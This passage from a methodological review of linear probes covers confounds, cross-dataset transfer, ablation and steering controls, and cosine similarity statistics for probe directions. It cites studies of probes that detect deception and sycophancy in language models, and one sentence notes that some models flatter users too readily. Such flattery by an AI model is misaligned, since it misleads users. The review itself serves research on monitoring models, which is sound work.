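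How much a probe adds over a text-only baseline depends on the category. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe to predict whether the next verb in a sentence will be singular or plural. The probe reached about 93%, compared with 84.7% for a baseline that used only the last word before the verb. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studies models that flatter or agree with users too readily. There, TF-IDF on the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for different operations in written reasoning. Its probes beat the text-only classifiers overall, but not for decomposition (breaking a problem into parts), which tends to be marked by stock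 phrases in the text.

A stricter comparison uses texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, and includes 220 requests with misleading wording. On these requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate on the property that the wording disguised, while classifiers based on word sequences or on E5, a separate text encoder, reached about 62%.

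A high score from a text-only baseline, such as bag-of-words, doesn't mean that the model fails to represent toxicity, because insults are part of what makes a text toxic. A probe that beats word counts may still be using a confound that the counts don't capture, such as the layout of a page.

Tracing a probe's score back to features inside the model can expose such cues. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a "reasoning" probe to distinguish questions that require combining several facts from questions that require only one. The two kinds of question came from different datasets. Tracing the probe's score showed that one feature contributed to it for 71 of the multi-step questions and none of the single-fact questions. This feature responded to phrases such as "formal or casual", so it apparently marked questions that offer a choice between two things,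 whatever reasoning they required.

### Transfer to a new dataset

If a probe has learned a general category rather than a quirk of its training data, it should also work on data from a new source. To test this, a researcher trains the probe on one dataset, freezes its weights and tests it on another. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) did this in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, using probes that predict a language learner's proficiency from an essay. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. They scored the probes on agreement with the official proficiency levels, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and larger errors count more.

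When the training and test essays came from the same nine collections, the probes' average score was 0.587. When the probes were tested on a collection left out of training, the average was 0.379, and their advantage over a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Identifying the collection helps a probe predict the level because the levels are unevenly distributed across collections. In the Italian collection, for example, 775 of 806 essays belong to two levels. Part of the drop may instead come from differences in rating methods, since the same level may not mean quite the same thing in every collection.

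Researchers have tested transfer most often with truth probes. In an early comparison on Llama-2-13B, *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes and tested them across 18 datasets. Of the probes from middle and late layers, 36% achieved more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new dataset. This measure can overstate transfer, because if the best probe on a two-choice dataset is only 62.5% accurate, random guessing also achieves 80% of its accuracy.

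Later results are more mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes often fail to transfer between tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. They transferred well among five types of true and false statements, but to only some tests of honesty. One probe, trained on lies told when the model was expected to lie, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the true and false statements.

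A confound that reverses between datasets could explain a score so far below chance. Suppose activations are t(T + F) in the first dataset and t(T − F) in the second, where T is the general truth direction and F, perpendicular to it, encodes a confound. A difference-of-means probe trained on the first dataset points along T + F. On the second dataset, its score for an example with label t is

t(T + F)·(T − F) = t(‖T‖² − ‖F‖²)

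If F is longer than T, the probe gets every label wrong, even though both datasets contain the same truth direction. Training on equal numbers of examples from both would cancel F. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trains one probe on all its datasets, and that probe performs well on all of them. So when a probe fails to transfer, that is evidence against the probe, not evidence that no general direction exists.

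Text-only baselines also help here by showing how much transfer wording alone can explain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on the wording of one dataset and tests it on another. When trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested on statements about which is smaller, the classifier scored 0%. This would happen if it learned which numbers tend to come first in true statements, because that pattern reverses in the second dataset. On the same transfer, published difference-of-means probes scored 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B. The smaller model's probe apparently followed the order of the numbers rather than the truth of the statement. Across truth datasets more generally, the text classifier was close to chance, so wording alone can't explain the probes' success there.

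Transfer also depends on what the model is asked to do. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on arithmetic statements and tests them on simple facts. Without instructions, a probe trained on one set of arithmetic problems averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the facts, but a probe trained on another set transferred weakly. When the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was true, probes from both sets transferred well, with AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.96. A researcher who tested only without instructions might have attributed the second probe's weak transfer to the model rather than to the prompt.

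A probe can also fail because it puts its weight on the wrong directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three new datasets. The directions with the largest weights seemed to encode surface features of the training source. Limiting the probe to a small, well-chosen set of principal components raised its performance almost to that of a probe trained on the new dataset. Choosing the best components requires labels from that dataset, so the result shows that transferable information exists but not that a researcher could find it in advance. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model choose components by reading the texts that activated them most and least. This closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

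### Decodable but unused

A probe can avoid every confound and still detect something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. To find out whether a model uses a category, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

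To test whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed them from the model's representations and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it.

The simplest way to remove a probe direction w of length one is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

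Removing the probe's direction sets its score to a constant, but other directions may still carry the category. In an earlier example, the category averages differed by 4 on a noisy axis and by 1 on a quiet one, and the best probe relied almost entirely on the quiet axis. After the researcher removes that probe's direction, a new probe can still reach 58% accuracy by using the noisy axis. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after the removal, the model may be using the category information that remains.

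*LEACE* avoids this by making the category averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Later layers might rebuild the category from other information, so concept scrubbing repeats the removal at every layer. Neither step rules out confounds. If all the deductive questions have four options and all the abductive ones have two, removing the difference between their averages also removes information about the number of options, and losing either kind of information could change the model's behaviour.

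Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one. Almost any large enough change will affect the output, so the researcher also has to try random directions of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B on at most 15 questions that it had answered incorrectly, using the difference between the average activations of two reasoning types. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, which might have looked impressive without a control. But 20 random directions corrected 31.7% on average, and five of them did at least as well as the chosen direction:

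p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

The test gives no evidence that the direction matters, but it was too small to rule out an effect. Six correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from 16% to 68%. The direction also includes every difference in format between the two benchmarks, and a corrected answer does not show that the type of reasoning changed. A better test would compute the direction from matched pairs and measure whether the model's argument changes from one type to the other.

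Random directions can also be too weak a control. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a random direction in thousands of dimensions lies almost entirely outside them. The difference between two groups' average activations is more likely to lie within them, and may affect the model more for that reason alone. A fairer control is the difference between the averages after shuffling the group labels, scaled to the same length as the original difference.

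Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which components of a truth probe affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively when given factual statements. A sparse autoencoder split the layer 20 activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the roughly two expected by chance.

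They then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. The last column comes from a check on statements they had not used for the rankings.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Check on new statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from the design, because the second ranking estimates how much each feature affects the answer. The features that were high only in the probe's ranking also changed more answers than random features did. But they changed fewer answers than the shared features, even though they shifted the probe's score about five times as much, so the size of a probe's response is a poor guide to what the model uses.

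Palit and colleagues found a sharper separation for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered that score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the model's next token on any prompt. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the next tokens. These results concern only one token per prompt. After an insult, a model might produce the same next token with or without a representation of toxicity, while its response a few sentences later still depends on that representation.

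## What do cosine similarities between probe directions show?

A researcher can train one probe for each of several related categories and compare the weight vectors by cosine similarity to try to infer how the model relates the categories. If probes for deductive and inductive reasoning pointed in almost the same direction, for example, the model might represent both simply as reasoning, whereas perpendicular probes might mean that it represents them separately. But each direction is an estimate from a limited sample, and the angle between two of them also depends on the number of examples, the texts used for contrast and the training method.

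### One probe per category

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each type of harmful request, such as employment scams or racial hate. Each probe learned to separate 10 harmful prompts from 10 safe ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The researchers then measured what share of the 55 weight vectors' total squared length lies along a single direction. That share was at least 95% at all but one layer, so they conclude that the model represents harmfulness in a nearly one-dimensional way.

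For k vectors of equal length with an average cosine of c, this share is roughly

[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

A share of 95% therefore implies an average cosine of about 0.95. The choice of safe prompts could also explain such a high value. All the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, so each probe could succeed by recognising the dataset, and 55 probes that did this would point in almost the same direction. The probes were 90% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but when Shah and colleagues combined them to distinguish requests in another harmful dataset from school maths problems, accuracy averaged only 65%.

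Using the same contrast examples for two probes raises the cosine between their directions, even when the categories are unrelated. If m_A and m_B are the average activations of two categories and m₀ is that of a shared set of neutral texts, the difference-of-means directions are m_A − m₀ and m_B − m₀. In thousands of dimensions, the averages of three unrelated samples of equal size are almost equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. The angle at m₀ is therefore about 60 degrees, and the cosine is about 0.5.

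*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compared probe directions for six unrelated properties, including tense, topic and grammaticality. The average cosine between directions was 0.53 when all six probes used the same 40 neutral statements, and 0.013 when each property had its own matched neutral sentences. The paper attributes the higher figure to a general difference between neutral and other content, but the geometry of sharing one neutral set would alone produce a value close to it.

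### Chance and sampling noise

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 between two probes would be strong evidence of a relation.

The standard is often too lenient, because activations vary mostly along a few directions and the errors in their averages do too. On uncorrelated axes with standard deviations σ_k, the cosine between two difference-of-means directions that contain nothing but noise has a standard deviation of about

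√(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The typical size of a chance cosine is 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates, only if all axes have the same variance. If 100 axes shared all the variance equally, it would be 0.1, however many coordinates the model had. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations with 8,192 coordinates, so a cosine of 0.1 could easily be chance. A researcher can measure the right baseline by repeatedly shuffling the labels in both datasets, retraining both probes and recomputing the cosine.

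Noise also lowers the cosine between two probes for the same concept, as in the two-category example, where independent probes trained on 20 examples per category agreed at only 0.09. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives a general formula for the two halves of one sample. For two separate samples with n examples per category, it becomes

r ≈ 1 / (1 + 2d/(nρ²))

where ρ is the distance between the category averages divided by the standard deviation of one coordinate within a category. The numerator and denominator of the cosine explain the formula. The errors in the two directions are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product, but they do add to both lengths. In the example, d is 6,400 and ρ is 2/0.25 = 8, so r is 1/(1 + 10), or 0.09.

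If two concepts have directions with a true cosine of c, their estimated directions have an expected cosine of about

c × √(r_A r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the values of r for the two probes. With r = 0.09 for both, identical concepts give 0.09, concepts 60 degrees apart give 0.045, and perpendicular ones give 0. A researcher who saw 0.09 and concluded that the model keeps the concepts separate would be wrong.

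Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_A r_B) corrects for this. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same correction to compare the geometry of different models. It always reports the raw value next to the corrected one, because dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. In the example, an observed cosine of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.0125 becomes 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

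The correction assumes that the two samples are independent. If they share texts, they also share noise, which raises the cosine. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared sentiment directions from Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts after translation into English and back. In all 15 comparisons, the cosine was higher than the reliability of the two directions would allow if the samples were independent.

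### How reproducible are real directions?

A strong contrast between categories can give a very stable direction. Varshney used 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, with 1,536-dimensional activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Across the six layers tested, ρ was between 33 and 61, and directions from the two halves of the data had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99. By the formula above, directions from two samples with only 20 prompts per category would still have a cosine of about 0.88 to 0.96. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so ρ also reflects any other differences between those datasets.

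When directions are this stable, even a high cosine can be evidence of a change. Varshney compared the direction in the original model with the directions in copies with weights compressed to 8 or 4 bits. The cosine was 0.9999 for the 8-bit copy and 0.965, an angle of 15 degrees, for the 4-bit copy. Within the 4-bit copy, directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The directions in the original and the 4-bit copy were computed from the same prompts, so much of the sampling noise cancels, and their cosine should have been higher than 0.980 if compression had changed nothing. Varshney therefore concludes that 4-bit compression rotated the direction.

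Other contrasts are much less stable. Said and colleagues collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages about the same topic in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly split 15 topics into two groups, computed a difference-of-means direction from each group, and averaged the cosine between the two directions across splits. With last-token activations from four models, the average ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance. Even where the Yoruba average was lowest, at 0.10, a probe was 62.5% accurate.

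The weight vectors of logistic-regression probes agreed less than difference-of-means directions did in all 23 comparisons. All the probes used one fixed penalty on large weights, so a different penalty might narrow this gap. Still, two studies that train their directions differently can report different cosine similarities for the same pair of categories.

High cosine similarity between directions fitted to two halves of a dataset doesn't show that they represent the intended category. In one model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the directions from the two halves of the Yoruba data had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The direction at that layer also had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction that separates long sentences from short ones.

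### Weighting directions by their variance

A probe's weights matter only through the scores they produce, so one way to compare two probes is to correlate their scores on the same inputs. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The scores w_A·h and w_B·h have covariance w_AᵀΣw_B, and their variances are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B. Their correlation is therefore

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

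This is Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It equals ordinary cosine similarity when the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, it gives more weight to directions along which they vary more. The name can mislead, because Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far apart data points are, gives less weight to those directions. Ying and colleagues explain that the weighting is reversed because, when the data are rescaled, a probe's weights must be rescaled inversely to keep its scores the same.

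Ordinary cosine can greatly understate how similarly two probes score inputs. Suppose activations have one axis with a standard deviation of 10 and 100 axes with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two probes both have a weight of 1 on the first axis. On the other axes, each probe's weights have a total squared length of 9 and are unrelated to the other probe's. The ordinary cosine is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, but the probes give almost identical scores, and the Mahalanobis cosine is about 100/(100 + 0.09) = 0.999.

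The ordinary cosine can also be far too high. If two probes have weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) on two axes, their ordinary cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. But if activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first axis and 10 along the second, the second axis determines nearly all the variation in each probe's score. The probes then rank inputs in almost exactly opposite order, and their Mahalanobis cosine is −0.998.

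Probes often have noisy weights on low-variance axes. The sampling error in Δ_k, the difference between the category averages on axis k, is proportional to σ_k, the standard deviation on that axis. Fisher's discriminant divides Δ_k by σ_k², so the error in the weight is proportional to 1/σ_k. If one axis has a hundredth of another's standard deviation, its weight has a hundred times the error. A penalty on large weights reduces these errors, but a weak penalty leaves many of them in place.

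Exactly perpendicular directions can decode the same category. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a probe on several kinds of true and false statements, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this produced five directions with an ordinary cosine similarity of zero between each pair, and all five distinguished true from false statements with high accuracy across the datasets.

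### Predicting transfer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also tested whether probes with more similar directions transfer better to each other's datasets. The researchers trained a probe on each dataset, then compared the directions of each pair of probes and measured the first probe's AUROC on the second probe's dataset. On Llama-3.3-70B, Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, and ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. A probe trained on statements that are true or false by definition reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though its ordinary cosine similarity to the probe trained on empirical facts was near zero.

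This finding weakens one argument in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which reports ordinary cosines below 0.5 for most pairs of truth probes and treats them as evidence that truthfulness is specific to each task. In that study, cosine correlated with transfer at only 0.59. The probes often failed to transfer, which is still evidence for task specificity, but the low cosines add little to it because probes that transfer well can also have them.

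Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models, layers and types of category. The table gives R² for five of their eight conditions. In the other three, which used different layers of Llama-3.3-70B, R² was at least 0.96 for the Mahalanobis version and at most 0.63 for ordinary cosine.

| Model | Categories | Mahalanobis | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
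| Llama-3.3-70B | Gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General language benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

When Ying and colleagues weighted each coordinate by its own variance but ignored the correlations between coordinates, R² on the general benchmarks fell from 0.94 to 0.002.

### The signal-to-noise argument

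The close relation between AUROC and Mahalanobis cosine similarity has a simple mathematical explanation. Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio of the transferred probe on the new dataset. It is the difference between the average scores of the two categories, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a category. If those scores follow normal distributions,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

The reference probe, trained on the new dataset, has the largest possible ratio, which an earlier section called D. If D is very large, the reference probe's score is practically the label itself. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of the two probes is then the correlation between the transferred probe's score and the label. With equally common categories, that score is +s/2 or −s/2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is

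(s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²)

Both AUROC and this correlation rise steeply at first and then level off. Plotted against each other, they form almost a straight line.

| s | Mahalanobis cosine similarity | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

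For any D, Ying and colleagues prove that the similarity is

(s/D) × √((1 + D²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

The proof also shows that the straight line fails when D is small, because even the best probe is then inaccurate, although its similarity to the reference is still 1. With D = 1, a similarity of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.76. In simulations with D between 0.1 and 2, a single line fitted to all the datasets had an R² of 0.67.

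The slope changes when one category is more common than the other. With s = 2, AUROC is 0.92 regardless of the categories' proportions, but the similarity falls from 0.71 when they are equally common to about 0.27 when one makes up 2% of the data. R² also depends on the reference direction. On the truthfulness data, replacing logistic regression with difference-of-means directions lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79, because the difference of means can be far from Fisher's direction. Using the covariance within categories instead of the overall covariance lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83.

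Ying and colleagues report that D was above 20 on every real dataset, but they computed it on the examples used to fit the reference direction. There were fewer examples than dimensions, so Fisher's discriminant could separate them almost perfectly regardless of what the model encodes. The separation may be much smaller on new data, where even an AUROC of 0.95 requires a ratio of only 2.3. Overfitting may even help produce the straight line by making the reference probe's scores on its training data match the labels.

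The method needs labelled examples from the new dataset to train the reference probe. A researcher with these labels can measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly, so the similarity is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method such as CCS could supply the reference direction without labels. But CCS can find the wrong feature, as it did when researchers added "banana" or "shed" to film reviews.

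A high Mahalanobis cosine similarity also doesn't show that two probes detect the same property. If format and reasoning type coincide in a dataset, a perfect probe for format and a perfect probe for reasoning type give perfectly correlated scores and have a similarity of 1. On a dataset that pairs every format with every reasoning type, their similarity would be about zero.

### Six moral foundations

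*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measures ordinary cosine similarity between probes trained on a small dataset. The dataset covers the six foundations of moral concern in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one matched but neutral, and 32 of the pairs are used for training. The study trains one probe per foundation at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions.

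The study distinguishes three possible results. If all six directions nearly coincide, the model only detects that a text is about morality. If they are perpendicular, the model represents the foundations without relating them. Positive cosines between these extremes count as "integration". At layer 7, the 15 cosines ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 and averaged 0.26. The average was 0.013 for the six non-moral properties with their own matched sentences, although probes decoded those properties equally well.

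The comparison with non-moral properties is the study's strongest evidence. Both groups of probes used the same number of examples and the same training method, so these factors can't explain the difference between 0.26 and 0.013. The moral probes share something that the others don't, but it may be emotional charge rather than morality, since moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. The study did not test non-moral emotional sentences, as the paper states.

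The study also reports that the six directions span five dimensions, but six random directions would give the same result. The calculation first subtracts the directions' average, which leaves at most five dimensions.

Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns about individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups together. To test whether the model follows this division, the study compares cosines within the two groups with cosines between them, and repeats this for all ten ways of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the theory's division ranked first, the p-value would be 1/10, so the test cannot reach 0.05. The actual p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80 across layers, which is no evidence for the division and only weak evidence against it. A seventh category would allow 35 divisions into groups of three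 and four, and lower the minimum p-value to about 0.03.

### Why the bootstrap overstates stability

The average cosine of 0.26 is well below 1, but noise could explain part of the gap. If two independent probes for care also had a cosine of only 0.26, the six foundations might share a single direction. To check for noise, the study used a bootstrap. Each repetition draws 32 pairs at random, with replacement, from the 32 training pairs, trains a new probe on them, and computes its cosine with the original probe. The average over 200 repetitions was between 0.74 and 0.85, depending on foundation and layer. The study's threshold for a stable direction is 0.8.

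These values are less reassuring than they look, because the new probe and the original learn from the same pairs. A bootstrap average contains all the noise of the original average plus new noise of about the same size. If there is no signal at all, the squared length of the new direction is about twice that of the original, and a difference-of-means direction has an expected cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the original. More generally, the expected value is

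1 / √(2 − r)

where r is the cosine between directions from two independent samples of the original size.

| Bootstrap cosine | Cosine between independent samples |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 |

At layer 7, the bootstrap cosine averaged 0.82 over the six foundations, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.52. Dividing the observed cosine of 0.26 by 0.52 gives a corrected cosine of about 0.5. The probe directions would then be about 60 degrees apart instead of 75, so the foundations would be much more closely related but still clearly distinct. This estimate is rough because the study trained its probes by gradient descent and the formula is for differences of means.

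The study relaxes the threshold to 0.7 in a second experiment, on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. This experiment has 16 training pairs for each of 15 dilemma types, and 239 of the 240 combinations of dilemma type and layer pass. Pure noise in a difference of means would give a cosine similarity of about 0.72, so passing is almost no evidence of stability.

Noise also affects the main conclusion about dilemmas. At each type's best layer, an average of 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lies in the plane of its two foundation directions. The study takes the other 88% to represent the conflict itself, but that portion would also contain most of the sampling noise. Noise is less of a problem for another result, which compares cosines that noise lowers by similar amounts. The average cosine between dilemma directions was 0.27 when the dilemmas shared a foundation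 and 0.20 when they didn't (p = 0.0001). Shared vocabulary could still explain some of that difference.

Training probes on disjoint halves of the data avoids the bootstrap's problem. The researcher randomly splits the 32 pairs into two sets of 16, trains a probe on each, computes the cosine between the two probe directions, and averages the result over many splits. Because the two probes share no examples, directions made of pure noise have an expected cosine of zero. Related texts must stay in the same half, as in Said and colleagues' splits by topic. The stability scores for RAPTOR, described earlier, came from overlapping samples, so they have the same weakness as the bootstrap.

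Each half has only half the data, so the result understates the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

r_full = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

The noise formula above implies that doubling the sample halves the squared length of the error relative to that of the signal. If probes trained on 16 pairs had a cosine of 0.35, probes trained on 32 would have a cosine of about 0.52. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits its patients into two groups and measures how closely the estimates of the same direction from each group match. It then compares the cosine between two different directions with that figure instead of with 1.

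Comparing directions across independent datasets is a harder test. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also computed directions from five published vignettes per foundation, written by psychologists. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, directions for the same foundation from the two datasets had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. With five vignettes per foundation, noise alone could make the cosines this low. All six were positive, which suggests some common content, but that content could be morality in general. Showing that the model has a specific direction for care would require the two care directions to be more similar to each other than the care direction from one dataset is to, for example, the loyalty direction from the other.

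### Rotated directions and working probes

A probe can also remain useful when the direction changes between two versions of a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on four base models to recognise unsafe requests, using the 450 prompts in the XSTest test set. It then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. A second test used prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Rotation is the angle between the difference-of-means directions of the base model and its successor.

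| Successor | Rotation | Change in AUROC, XSTest | Change in AUROC, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 31–35° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Instruction-tuned | 17–34° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The amount of rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since distillation rotated 38 other directions by comparable amounts. The study built those directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

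If the categories formed round clouds and a probe pointed along the old direction, a rotation by an angle θ would leave the probe with a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the new model. For 35 degrees this is 82%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.85. The probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation in the distilled models, slightly more than the angles predict, probably because a probe responds only to movement along its weight vector w. Suppose distillation adds a vector p to the difference between the category averages. If p is perpendicular to w and 0.7 times as long as the original difference, it can rotate that difference by 35 degrees without changing the gap between the two categories' scores.

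The study also trained new probes on the distilled models. Their weight vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.67 to 0.77 with those of the base models' probes. The study treats these values as lower bounds on the real agreement, because it did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ. It recommends testing a probe directly on the new model before reusing it, since cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked.
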